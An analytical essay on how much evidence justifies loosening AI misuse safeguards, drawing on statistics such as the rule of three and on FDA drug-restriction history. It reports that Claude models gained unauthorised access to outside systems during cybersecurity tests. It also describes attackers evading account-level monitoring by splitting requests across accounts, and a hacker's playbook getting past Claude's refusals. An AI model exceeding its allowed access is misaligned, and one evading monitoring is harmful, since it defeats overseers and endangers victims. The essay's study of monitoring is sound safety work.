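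Developers can also look at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 10 million accounts that make ten each, apart from five attackers who make 20 dangerous requests each. If false alarms were random, only about one honest account would be flagged three or more times in the month, while all five attackers almost certainly would be. But false alarms aren't random. If 10,000 security professionals accounted for half of them, each would be flagged about five times, and investigators would find thousands of honest professionals alongside the five attackers. Identity checks help developers recognize which accounts have a good reason to look suspicious.

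### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations assume that attackers behave the same way after monitoring starts. But a criminal who learns that the developer has blocked an account can write requests differently, divide the work among several accounts or do part of it with another company's model. Kramár and his co-authors acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

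An attacker can evade a rule that counts flags per account by spreading requests over several accounts. Suppose a developer investigates any account with three flags, and the attacker disguises requests so that the classifier flags only one in five. If the attacker makes 30 requests from one account, the chance of an investigation is about 96%. If the attacker spreads them evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any of them is investigated falls to about 8%. The developer can partly make up for this by linking accounts that share payment details, devices or timing, but cannot see steps that the attacker takes with a downloaded model.

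A developer that plants test cases to measure how much misuse its staff miss should include whole campaigns. Testers could run 20 campaigns from single accounts and 20 that are each spread over several accounts and models. If the staff caught 18 of the first group but only four of the second, a low count of confirmed misuse would be some evidence that careless criminals were rarely misusing the model, but little evidence about organised groups. The developer should also record how far each campaign had got when it was caught, because catching an attacker at the second of ten steps can prevent the damage, while catching one at the tenth mainly helps the investigation afterwards. Some testers should use methods that the people who built the monitoring have never seen.

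The developer should repeat these tests whenever it widens access, because new users change the traffic. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of requests from the general public may wrongly flag a far larger share from security professionals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends a two-step check for medical AI that makes predictions, such as diagnoses. The first step tests whether the incoming data have changed, and the second tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than an amount chosen in advance. Both tests have stated error rates. The paper does not cover language models, but the same steps would suit a misuse classifier. It cites a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools.

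The second step requires knowing the right answers, which Dolin and his co-authors say are often late, expensive or unavailable. For misuse, experts would have to decide whether each sampled request was dangerous. The sample should include requests that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. If one request in a million is dangerous, a simple random sample of even 100,000 passed requests would probably include none. The developer can sample more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold and from accounts linked to earlier misuse, and correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of dangerous requests. Well-disguised requests with very low scores would still be rare in such a sample, so the planted campaigns are also needed.

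## What a period without known harm can prove

Suppose 200 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing, have spent six months using a model with fewer blocks, and the developer knows of no misuse by any of them. A simple formula shows how far this record supports admitting more users, but its assumptions often fail for AI models.

### The rule of three

Surgeons faced this question in the 1990s, when keyhole operations were spreading and some surgeons claimed no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a disaster could still happen even if none had yet, and recommended a formula for estimating the highest risk consistent with a clean record.

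Let p be the chance that any one organisation misuses the model, and assume that the organisations act independently. The chance that none of n organisations misuses it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

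p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend when n is above 30. For 200 organisations the bound is 1.5%. The developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. The bound is also not a best guess, since the true rate may be much lower.

The formula assumes that the developer notices every case. If it notices only a share d of them, a clean record is easier to get, and the bound becomes:

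p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If the developer would notice one case in five, the bound for the same 200 organisations rises to 7.5%, or 15 of them.

The developer will rarely know the detection rate d exactly. If its staff caught ten of 50 planted cases, d could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which puts the upper bound on the misuse rate between about 4.5% and 14%. The higher figure combines a pessimistic detection rate with a pessimistic misuse rate, so it is more cautious than the 95% label suggests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding pessimism in this way when people combine several probabilities.

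A general release needs a much lower misuse rate because so many people use the model. To show that fewer than one account in 100,000 misuses it, a developer would need 300,000 accounts with no detected misuse if it detects every case, or 1.5 million if it detects one in five. Even then, there could be almost 1,000 cases among 100 million users.

Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and Waymo had driven about 20 million by then.

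### From vetted users to the public

The rule of three applies only to people like those already observed. The organisations that Anthropic vetted for Glasswing have little reason to attack anyone. Their record would probably be clean even if the safeguards were useless, so it is evidence about the vetting, not about how well the safeguards would stop criminals.

If one in 10,000 members of the public wanted to use the model for an attack, a release to 100 million people would reach 10,000 would-be attackers. Good vetting might have kept all of them out of the first 200 organisations given access.

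A clean record among the public is more relevant, but it leaves out people who have not signed up yet. A criminal who wants working exploits has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to write them, but may open an account the day after the developer lifts that block. The 300,000 accounts with no known harm before the change would therefore not include the users who pose the most risk after it.

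### Harm that appears late

Some harm comes to light long after a product is in use. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of an adverse reaction was four years. More recent delays are shorter but still long by the standards of AI. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and at least three quarters of those 36 had still faced no such action 15 months after approval.

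AI misuse can also stay hidden after the damage is done. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a hacker used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025, stealing 150 gigabytes of data. The report was based on research that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, published in late February. Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly available data while looking for traces of hackers online. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Mexico's electoral institute, one of the bodies Gambit named, said it had found no breach. A developer that relied on victims' reports could have seen no sign of harm from those accounts in January, and perhaps for much longer.

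Delay in detecting misuse has the same effect on the formula as poor detection. Suppose a developer would eventually learn of one case of misuse in five, after a delay equally likely to be any length up to 12 months. It opens access to 200 organisations and checks the record after three months. Any misuse would have happened six weeks earlier on average, so the developer would know of only an eighth of the cases it will eventually learn about. The detection rate falls from 20% to 2.5% and the upper bound rises to about 60%, which makes three months without known misuse almost worthless as evidence.

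This applies more to misuse in biology, where someone might spend a year in a laboratory acting on a few answers, than to misuse the developer can recognise in its own logs on the day it happens.

### Accounts that are not independent

The calculation treats 300,000 quiet accounts as 300,000 separate pieces of evidence, but they may all be quiet for the same reason. If nobody has published a working jailbreak in June, almost every account will be quiet that month, but hundreds of people may use one within a week if someone posts it on a forum in July. The quiet accounts in June showed only that no such jailbreak was circulating then, so a million more of them would have added little evidence.

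In four incidents with a shared cause, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. Thousands of clean tests from other partners would have given little warning of these failures.

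Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out how much dependence between tests matters for safety software, using a nuclear power station's protection system as their example. Besides the probability of failure, their model includes the chance that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, a system that fails once keeps failing and one that succeeds keeps succeeding. If the probability of failure is one in 10,000, such a system has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million, so running more tests adds no evidence.

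Even slight doubt that successes are independent can greatly reduce the confidence that a failure-free record justifies. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify while allowing a 5% chance that successes cluster. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. An extremely long run of successes increasingly suggests that the tests are too easy or that failures go undetected, rather than that the software is good. Likewise, a developer with 100 million users and no sign of attempted misuse should suspect that its monitoring is missing something.

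### Borrowing an earlier model's record

A new model or filter means the old record describes a system no longer in use. Strictly, the count should restart at zero, which for Fable 5 would have meant three restarts by the start of September. But discarding the old record would waste relevant evidence, particularly when the change is small.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a way to count part of a system's earlier operating record after its conditions change. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city through the winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, because it involves less rain and darkness. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer driving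 situations.

After 200 summer situations without a failure, the most cautious answer is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. More winter driving would add very little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether the two seasons are comparable.

The method depends on the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. That is plausible when a developer tightens a filter on the same model for the same users, as Anthropic did in July. It is much harder to defend when the developer loosens a filter, and harder still when the developer introduces a stronger model. A stronger model gives successful attackers more help and attracts people who had no use for the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car itself unchanged and left software updates to future work, so their exchange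 rate of about eight to one is probably too generous for a new model.

Partners that protected their accounts well for six months will probably continue to do so with the next model. The number of failed jailbreak attempts is less informative about the next model, because it depends on a particular filter.

Drug companies can also borrow earlier data. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, advises them to consider the quality and relevance of such data and to justify their approach before the trial begins. Before an AI developer knows whether an old model's record is clean, it could likewise write down how much of that record it will count. Otherwise it can easily find reasons to keep a good record and discard a bad one.

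### Combining tests with a quiet record

A developer usually knows something about its safeguards before release because it has tested them. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge, called the prior, with what happens afterwards. In a simplified example, the safeguards are either strong, in which case 0.1% of organisations would misuse the model within six months, or weak, in which case 2% would. The developer initially considers both equally likely, then hires testers, who fail to break the safeguards. If testers would fail 70% of the time against strong safeguards and 30% of the time against weak ones, the probability that the safeguards are strong rises from 50% to 70%.

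Two hundred organisations then use the model for six months with no known misuse. If the developer notices all misuse, the chance of this record is 81.9% with strong safeguards (0.999²⁰⁰) and 1.76% with weak ones (0.98²⁰⁰). The record is therefore about 46.5 times as likely if the safeguards are strong. Multiplying the earlier odds of 7 to 3 by 46.5 gives odds of about 109 to 1 that the safeguards are strong, or a probability of 99%.

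If the developer notices only one case in five, the two chances are 96% and 45%, and the probability rises only to 83%. The table gives the result for other detection rates and priors.

| Probability that safeguards are strong, before the quiet period | After it, if all misuse is noticed | If one case in five is noticed | If one case in 50 is noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 68% | 52% |
| 70% | 99% | 83% | 72% |
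| 90% | 99.8% | 95% | 91% |

If a developer is good at detecting harm, a period without known harm is such strong evidence that the developer reaches nearly the same conclusion whatever the attack tests found. Almost all its confidence still comes from those tests when detection is poor. People who trust attack tests and people who trust records of use could therefore settle part of their disagreement by measuring the detection rate.

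A quiet record also casts doubt on the monitoring if nobody has measured how much misuse it catches. Suppose the developer starts with a 70% prior that its safeguards are strong, and thinks its staff are equally likely to notice all misuse or only one case in 50. After six quiet months, the probability that the safeguards are strong rises to 82%, but the probability that staff notice only one case in 50 also rises, from 50% to 63%.

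### Anthropic's usage review of June 2026

Shortly after Fable 5's launch on 9 June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also said the hacker had coaxed the model past its own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had circumvented the safeguards to produce "genuinely dangerous content".

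The review could cover only a few days of public use because Fable 5 had just become public. SecurityWeek does not report how many conversations Anthropic searched, how it searched them, or how much it might have missed. Suppose Anthropic searched 10 million sessions with a method that recognises one in five successful circumventions. If it found none, the upper bound would be 1.5 circumventions per million sessions, or 15 across all 10 million. If the method recognised only one in 100, the upper bound would be 300 across the same sessions.

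The words "genuinely dangerous" also narrow the claim. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards during the same few days, but Anthropic regarded what they obtained as routine defensive work, so its statement could be accurate despite the bypass. On 12 June Anthropic added that nobody had told it about a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is weaker evidence than a search of the logs, because a criminal would not tell Anthropic about a jailbreak.

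The review is reasonable evidence that Pliny's post had not led to widespread, obvious, dangerous misuse. It is very weak evidence about skilled attackers and no evidence about harm that takes months to appear. A developer could use the review to justify leaving access unchanged while investigating, but not to justify blocking fewer requests.

Anthropic's search for the four incidents in its cybersecurity tests shows how a large review can miss something. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and announced three incidents on 30 July. That search, which an AI agent had helped with, missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A better classifier would not have helped, because the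 first scan did not include those transcripts. A developer that reports a clean review should therefore say how it chose what to search as well as how many conversations it read.

### Counting near misses

Supporters of gradual access can reply that a developer can count blocked attempts, jailbreaks that did no damage, and planted tests instead of waiting for completed attacks. These events are much more common than completed attacks, so the developer can notice changes sooner. If experts confirm 400 malicious requests among those a filter blocked in one month and 520 in the next, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, whereas a rise from no known attacks to one could easily be.

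Near misses can also help reveal failures that led to no known harm. Suppose a developer confirms that its filter blocked 5,000 malicious attempts in a month. It also has testers plant 200 similar attempts, and six (3%) get past the filter. If real attackers succeed as often as the testers, about 155 malicious requests got through that month, with a plausible range from about 55 to 345. Even if the developer knows of no resulting harm, it can't conclude that the filter stopped every attacker.

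Near misses can be strong evidence, but only if they rise and fall with completed harms. California publishes how far self-driving cars travel between "disengagements", when a human has to intervene. A company could improve that figure by making its cars safer or by telling its drivers to intervene later. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce its count of blocked attempts by raising the threshold for blocking, even if just as many people attempted misuse. Skilled attackers may also have few of their attempts blocked.

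An attack may also continue after a blocked request. Claims Journal reports that in the Mexican case, Claude refused some of the hacker's requests and called instructions to delete logs a red flag. The hacker then gave it a detailed playbook, which got past its refusals. A developer that counted each refusal as a success would have recorded several successes during a campaign that ended in a large theft. It would learn more by tracking what each account did after a block.

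Near misses also differ in importance. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock work that is probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. A developer that counts them all together could miss a shift from minor jailbreaks to universal ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a similar problem with driverless cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a car's log records that its safety monitor made an error, but not whether this was a false alarm or a missed danger, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Similarly, a count of an AI filter's errors doesn't show whether it blocked programmers doing legitimate work or let criminals obtain working exploits.

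### What would raise confidence most

The bound from the rule of three depends equally on the number of users and the detection rate, but raising the detection rate puts nobody at additional risk. If a developer went from detecting one case in five to four in five, the bound for 200 organisations with no detected misuse would fall from 7.5% to about 1.9%. To reach the same bound with the old monitoring, it would have to admit 600 more organisations and detect no misuse among them. Developers should therefore improve their monitoring, and use planted attacks to measure how well it works, before admitting more users.

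The developer then needs a record from the people it plans to admit. For a public release, it could open the restricted capability to a random selection of ordinary accounts, including new ones, and keep it blocked for everyone else. Random selection matters because volunteers might be unusually honest or keen to attack. The developer would also have to stop criminals from opening hundreds of accounts to improve their chances of selection.

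Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that takes a similar approach to driverless cars. A small first deployment limits the damage if the cars prove unsafe, and each period without failure supports somewhat stronger predictions about the next. If an AI developer checked 30,000 randomly selected accounts using a method that detects four in five cases of misuse, and found none, it could put the rate of misuse below about one in 8,000. That could still mean up to about 12,500 cases among 100 million users, so each stage could justify only a limited expansion.

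Each stage would also have to last long enough for delayed harm to appear, with the same model and safeguards throughout. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 in less than three months. To collect six months of comparable evidence, it would have had to keep the selected accounts on the older model while everyone else moved to the new one.

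## What evidence has loosened, suspended and ended restrictions on drugs

Drug regulators have changed access to dangerous medicines several times because of what happened to patients after approval. In 2025 the FDA ended long-standing restrictions on the antipsychotic clozapine and on CAR-T cancer treatments. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab left the market in 2005 and returned the next year under tight control. The RotaShield vaccine and the painkiller rofecoxib left the market permanently. The evidence behind these decisions ranged from 15 reports to decades of blood tests.

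### How the FDA restricts a drug

When the FDA thinks a label warning is not enough to keep a drug's benefits above its risks, it can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Some REMS only send information to doctors. Stricter ones contain "elements to assure safe use". According to PDR's *REMS Summary of Terms*, these can include special training for prescribers, certification of pharmacies, limits on which healthcare settings can use the drug, proof of safe conditions before each sale, and mandatory enrolment of patients in a registry. AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* counted about 75 programmes in late 2014, 39 of them with such elements.

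Clozapine had some of the strictest restrictions. A doctor took a course, enrolled the patient, ordered a blood test and entered the result in a central system. The pharmacist then checked the system, which was meant to authorise a sale only if the result was recent and acceptable, or if the doctor had decided to continue treatment despite a bad result.

The law also limits the restrictions the FDA can impose. According to a Supreme Court brief held by Policy Commons, they must be "commensurate" with a specific serious risk, and the agency must minimise the burden on patients' access. Manufacturers regularly submit assessments of how a programme is working, and those that sell clozapine had filed seven by 2024. These assessments can stop after three years if the risks are under control, according to the copy of the statute at CustomsMobile. In the official text at govinfo, safety information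 includes both evidence of new harm and new evidence about whether a REMS works.

### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerously low count of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can lead to fatal infections. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required weekly blood tests throughout treatment.

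The early figures justified this. In a briefing for its advisers, the FDA (2024) says the first label listed a 1.3% risk of severe neutropenia in the first year. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, about 3% of 585 cases had been fatal. The FDA attributes the fall to the blood tests, which let doctors stop the drug early. Some of the fall may instead reflect wider detection, because before routine testing doctors would mostly have found neutropenia in patients who were already ill. That would have inflated the early death rate, but probably not by enough to explain a drop this large.

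The blood-test requirement also produced the evidence for relaxing it. The maker of the original brand, Novartis, followed 96,821 American patients for up to five and a half years and found that the danger was concentrated at the start:

| Time since starting clozapine | Cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 |
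| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 |

In 1998 the FDA cut testing to once every two weeks after the first six months of treatment. Its advisers had wanted tests to become optional after a year, but the agency refused. In 2005 it reduced testing to once every four weeks after the first year.

The next evidence arose partly by accident. In 2015 the FDA merged six separate clozapine programmes into a single REMS, and the new computer system failed so badly that some patients could not get their medicine. The agency let pharmacies dispense the drug without every check, and it never enforced the full programme. In a correction to its briefing, the FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients got clozapine through such exceptions. American patients therefore took clozapine for nine years under looser restrictions than the programme formally required.

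The best study of patient outcomes, described in an FDA addendum (2024), used Department of Veterans Affairs records to follow 6,488 people who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023. About 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year. Investigators read the medical records of those who died and found one death that clozapine had definitely caused and another to which it might have contributed. Two deaths among 6,488 patients are compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000. The veterans were mostly older men whose doctors tested them often, so other patients may face a different risk.

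Elsewhere, doctors tested less often than the label advised. Insurance claims showed a median of 2.1 tests a month in the first six months instead of about four, although claims can miss tests done in hospital. The FDA still found very few deaths, but it acknowledged that it did not know how much the REMS had contributed to the testing that took place. It therefore had good evidence that the risk was low under a loosely enforced programme, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without a programme.

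The advisers were more confident. In November 2024 they voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require doctors and pharmacists to document and check blood tests through the REMS, and by the same margin that it did not require the programme's training, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). Most expected doctors to keep testing, as they do with other dangerous drugs that have no REMS. The member who dissented on documentation saw a role for it in the first 18 weeks, which was a reasonable compromise because the data showed that the risk was highest then.

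The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS on 24 February 2025, 17 months after it announced the review (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*). It formally removed the REMS in June. The danger remains, and the FDA (2025) still advises doctors to test patients as often as before, but a missing test result no longer stops the pharmacist from dispensing the drug. The lack of alternatives was a major factor in this decision, because clozapine is the only drug approved for schizophrenia that resists other treatment.

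### CAR-T and the thalidomide drugs

In CAR-T therapy, technicians alter a patient's immune cells to attack a blood cancer, and doctors then infuse them back into the patient. The treatment can cause a severe immune reaction called cytokine release syndrome, or damage the nervous system. From the first approval in 2017, the FDA required hospitals giving CAR-T to be certified and to keep tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction, ready on site.

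The FDA ended these requirements for six CAR-T therapies on 26 June 2025, mainly because guidelines for managing the side effects now existed and cancer specialists had long experience of using the therapies (FDA, 2025). Patients must now stay near a healthcare facility for two weeks. The old rules required four weeks near a treatment centre (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*). Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers and other late harm.

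The FDA published much less evidence for this decision than for clozapine. Its notice says that reports of the two side effects had "remained stable", but gives neither the number of reports nor the number of patients, so the true rate could have changed even if the number of reports did not. The professional experience is more persuasive. The side effects usually appear soon after the infusion, while specialists are already watching the patient, and the specialists have a treatment for the worst of them. ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025) adds that the society, which represents transplant and cell therapy specialists, brought together more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others in June 2023 to discuss the rules, so people who had to comply with the restriction helped make the case against it.

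In November 2026, the FDA partly loosened restrictions on thalidomide and its relatives lenalidomide and pomalidomide, which treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but can cause severe birth defects. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that the FDA told manufacturers to let some patients take pregnancy tests at home and to drop a survey that patients complete before treatment. These changes remove some of the inconvenience but keep the step that directly prevents the harm, because tests will be just as frequent and a patient still needs a negative result before a pharmacist can dispense the drug. The FDA had already accepted similar terms for a newer drug of the same type in August.

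### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis, won accelerated approval in November 2004. On 28 February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Investigators soon found a third case, in a man who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease and whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour. Three cases caused alarm because PML is extremely rare in people with healthy immune systems.

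The companies used the suspension to find out how common the infection was. The drug had been on sale for only three months, but trial records showed exactly who had taken it for longer. Yousry, Major and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, examined 3,116 of these patients and confirmed no further cases. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

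Patients had other drugs, such as interferon beta, but natalizumab had cut relapses by about two thirds in its main trial. Some patients told the FDA's advisers that they would accept the risk. In June 2006, about 15 months after the suspension, the FDA let the drug return to the market. Doctors, infusion centres and patients had to enrol in the TOUCH programme, and staff had to check each patient for new symptoms before every infusion.

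Wider use under this kind of monitoring then produced better evidence. *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) reported 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. This was about twice the first estimate but within its margin of error. The risk ranged from at most 0.09 per 1,000 in patients whose blood showed no sign of the virus that causes PML to about 11 per 1,000 in those who had the virus, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors could then steer the patients at highest risk towards other treatments.

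An AI developer that restores a suspended model could also set terms of access that let it learn who misuses the model. Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, and the published reasons for its return did not include an estimate of how often users got past its safeguards.

### RotaShield

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

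By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose. Only 12 of the reported cases fell in that week, so the reports alone did not show extra risk. But the CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, the cases clustered soon after the first dose, and early results from two other sources also pointed to a problem. On 16 July it advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November while investigators collected better data. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October, about 14 months after it was licensed.

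Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, later compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. The risk was about 22 times as high three to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants.

Pausing RotaShield on weak evidence was sensible in the United States, where rotavirus put many infants in hospital but killed few. In poorer countries it killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine could still have saved many lives there despite its risk. American infants had no replacement until 2006. The makers of the next two vaccines each tested their own on more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's.

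### Rofecoxib

Reports were much less useful for rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May 1999. The drug increased the risk of heart attacks, but many people who took it for arthritis were old enough to have heart attacks anyway. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one would not necessarily suspect the drug, and a report could not show whether it was to blame.

The first strong warning came from a trial that Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published in 2000 as *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*. Among about 8,000 patients, 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen might have protected the heart. The trial could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group, and the drug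 stayed on sale with a revised label.

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval, when a placebo trial settled the argument over its safety. The company had randomly assigned 2,586 people to the drug or a placebo to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, so the drug nearly doubled the rate. The decision to withdraw it was easier than it would have been for clozapine because patients could switch to many other painkillers.

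By then, American doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions for rofecoxib. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A comparison based on 72 events answered a question that years of ordinary use had left open, because the two groups differed only in what they took.

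If AI misuse added to ordinary fraud, the increase would be as hard to recognise from reports as these heart attacks were. To learn whether a looser filter increases fraud, a developer would need to loosen it for a random set of accounts and compare them with the rest. Merck's investigators could track heart attacks in both groups, but the developer would see only requests and answers, so it could not find out whether a phishing email had defrauded anyone.

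### Whether the conditions for loosening hold for AI

The FDA eased restrictions when doctors already understood the harm, its frequency was measurable, and doctors could manage the harm without the restriction. The table applies these conditions to misuse of an AI model.

| Condition | Clozapine and CAR-T | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| People understand the harm | Yes, after years of treating it | Largely, for familiar attacks such as ransomware | Only in outline, with few real cases to study |
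| Someone can measure its rate | Yes, from blood tests and hospital records | Partly, if the developer tests how much misuse it misses | Hardly, because cases are rare and may surface late |
| People can manage it without the restriction | Yes, by stopping clozapine or giving tocilizumab | Partly, by repairing flaws and closing accounts | Poorly, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer |

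Cyber misuse comes closest to meeting the first condition, but only for a given model, because an AI developer has to establish the harm again for each stronger one. Clozapine's 35 years of records all concerned a single danger.

A developer can meet the second condition, but not by waiting for complaints. The veterans' study was reliable because 97.7% of patients had at least one blood test on record, so investigators could find neutropenia that nobody had reported. A developer could use its logs in the same way to find unreported misuse. But criminals can disguise what they are doing, so the developer also has to plant test attacks to learn how many its monitoring would miss.

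Clozapine and cyber misuse differ most on the third condition. When veterans developed severe neutropenia during their first course of clozapine, their white cell counts returned to normal within two weeks in 81% of cases. Closing a criminal's account prevents further help from the model, but the criminal keeps any exploit it has already written. Defenders can make that exploit useless by repairing the flaw, and before widening access a developer could measure how fast they do so. No comparable repair exists for a pathogen that someone has already made.

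The drug cases also depended on whom the FDA was trusting. When it stopped enforcing blood tests for clozapine, it relied on doctors, who want their patients to live, to continue them voluntarily. Advice on a label does not restrain someone who intends harm. The 2025 decisions are therefore a better precedent for easing the conditions on verified defenders, who have their own reasons to keep an attack tool isolated, than for giving the public the same capability.

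Thalidomide is perhaps the closest match to AI among the drugs, because its worst harm falls on someone other than the patient, just as a cyberattack harms someone other than the user. The FDA cut the paperwork for thalidomide but kept the requirement for a negative pregnancy test before each sale. Anthropic made a similar choice when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter but kept virology and toxicology blocked. That update did not need to meet all the conditions in the table, provided the filter still catches the dangerous requests. Opening virology to everyone would have to meet them all, which it could not do on present evidence.

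### Restrictions that outlast their use

Restrictions can also do harm, which is harder to see because people who go untreated do not appear in side-effect databases. The FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans have treatment-resistant schizophrenia. In 2023 pharmacies dispensed clozapine to just under 148,000 people, equal to about 12% to 18% of that estimate. In the trial that supported the drug's approval, 30% of treatment-resistant patients responded to clozapine, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the advisory panel, told the meeting that she hoped for a way to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach", according to Psychiatric News (2024).

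Some of the exclusions had little to do with risk. Many people of African and Middle Eastern descent have naturally lower white cell counts with no apparent harm. Until 2015 the thresholds for clozapine made no allowance for this and kept many of them off the drug. Vetting for AI models can make the same kind of error when it bars independent researchers from using them to write exploits, regardless of their record. Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York cover harm from models, so they will not reveal the honest work that a restriction prevents.

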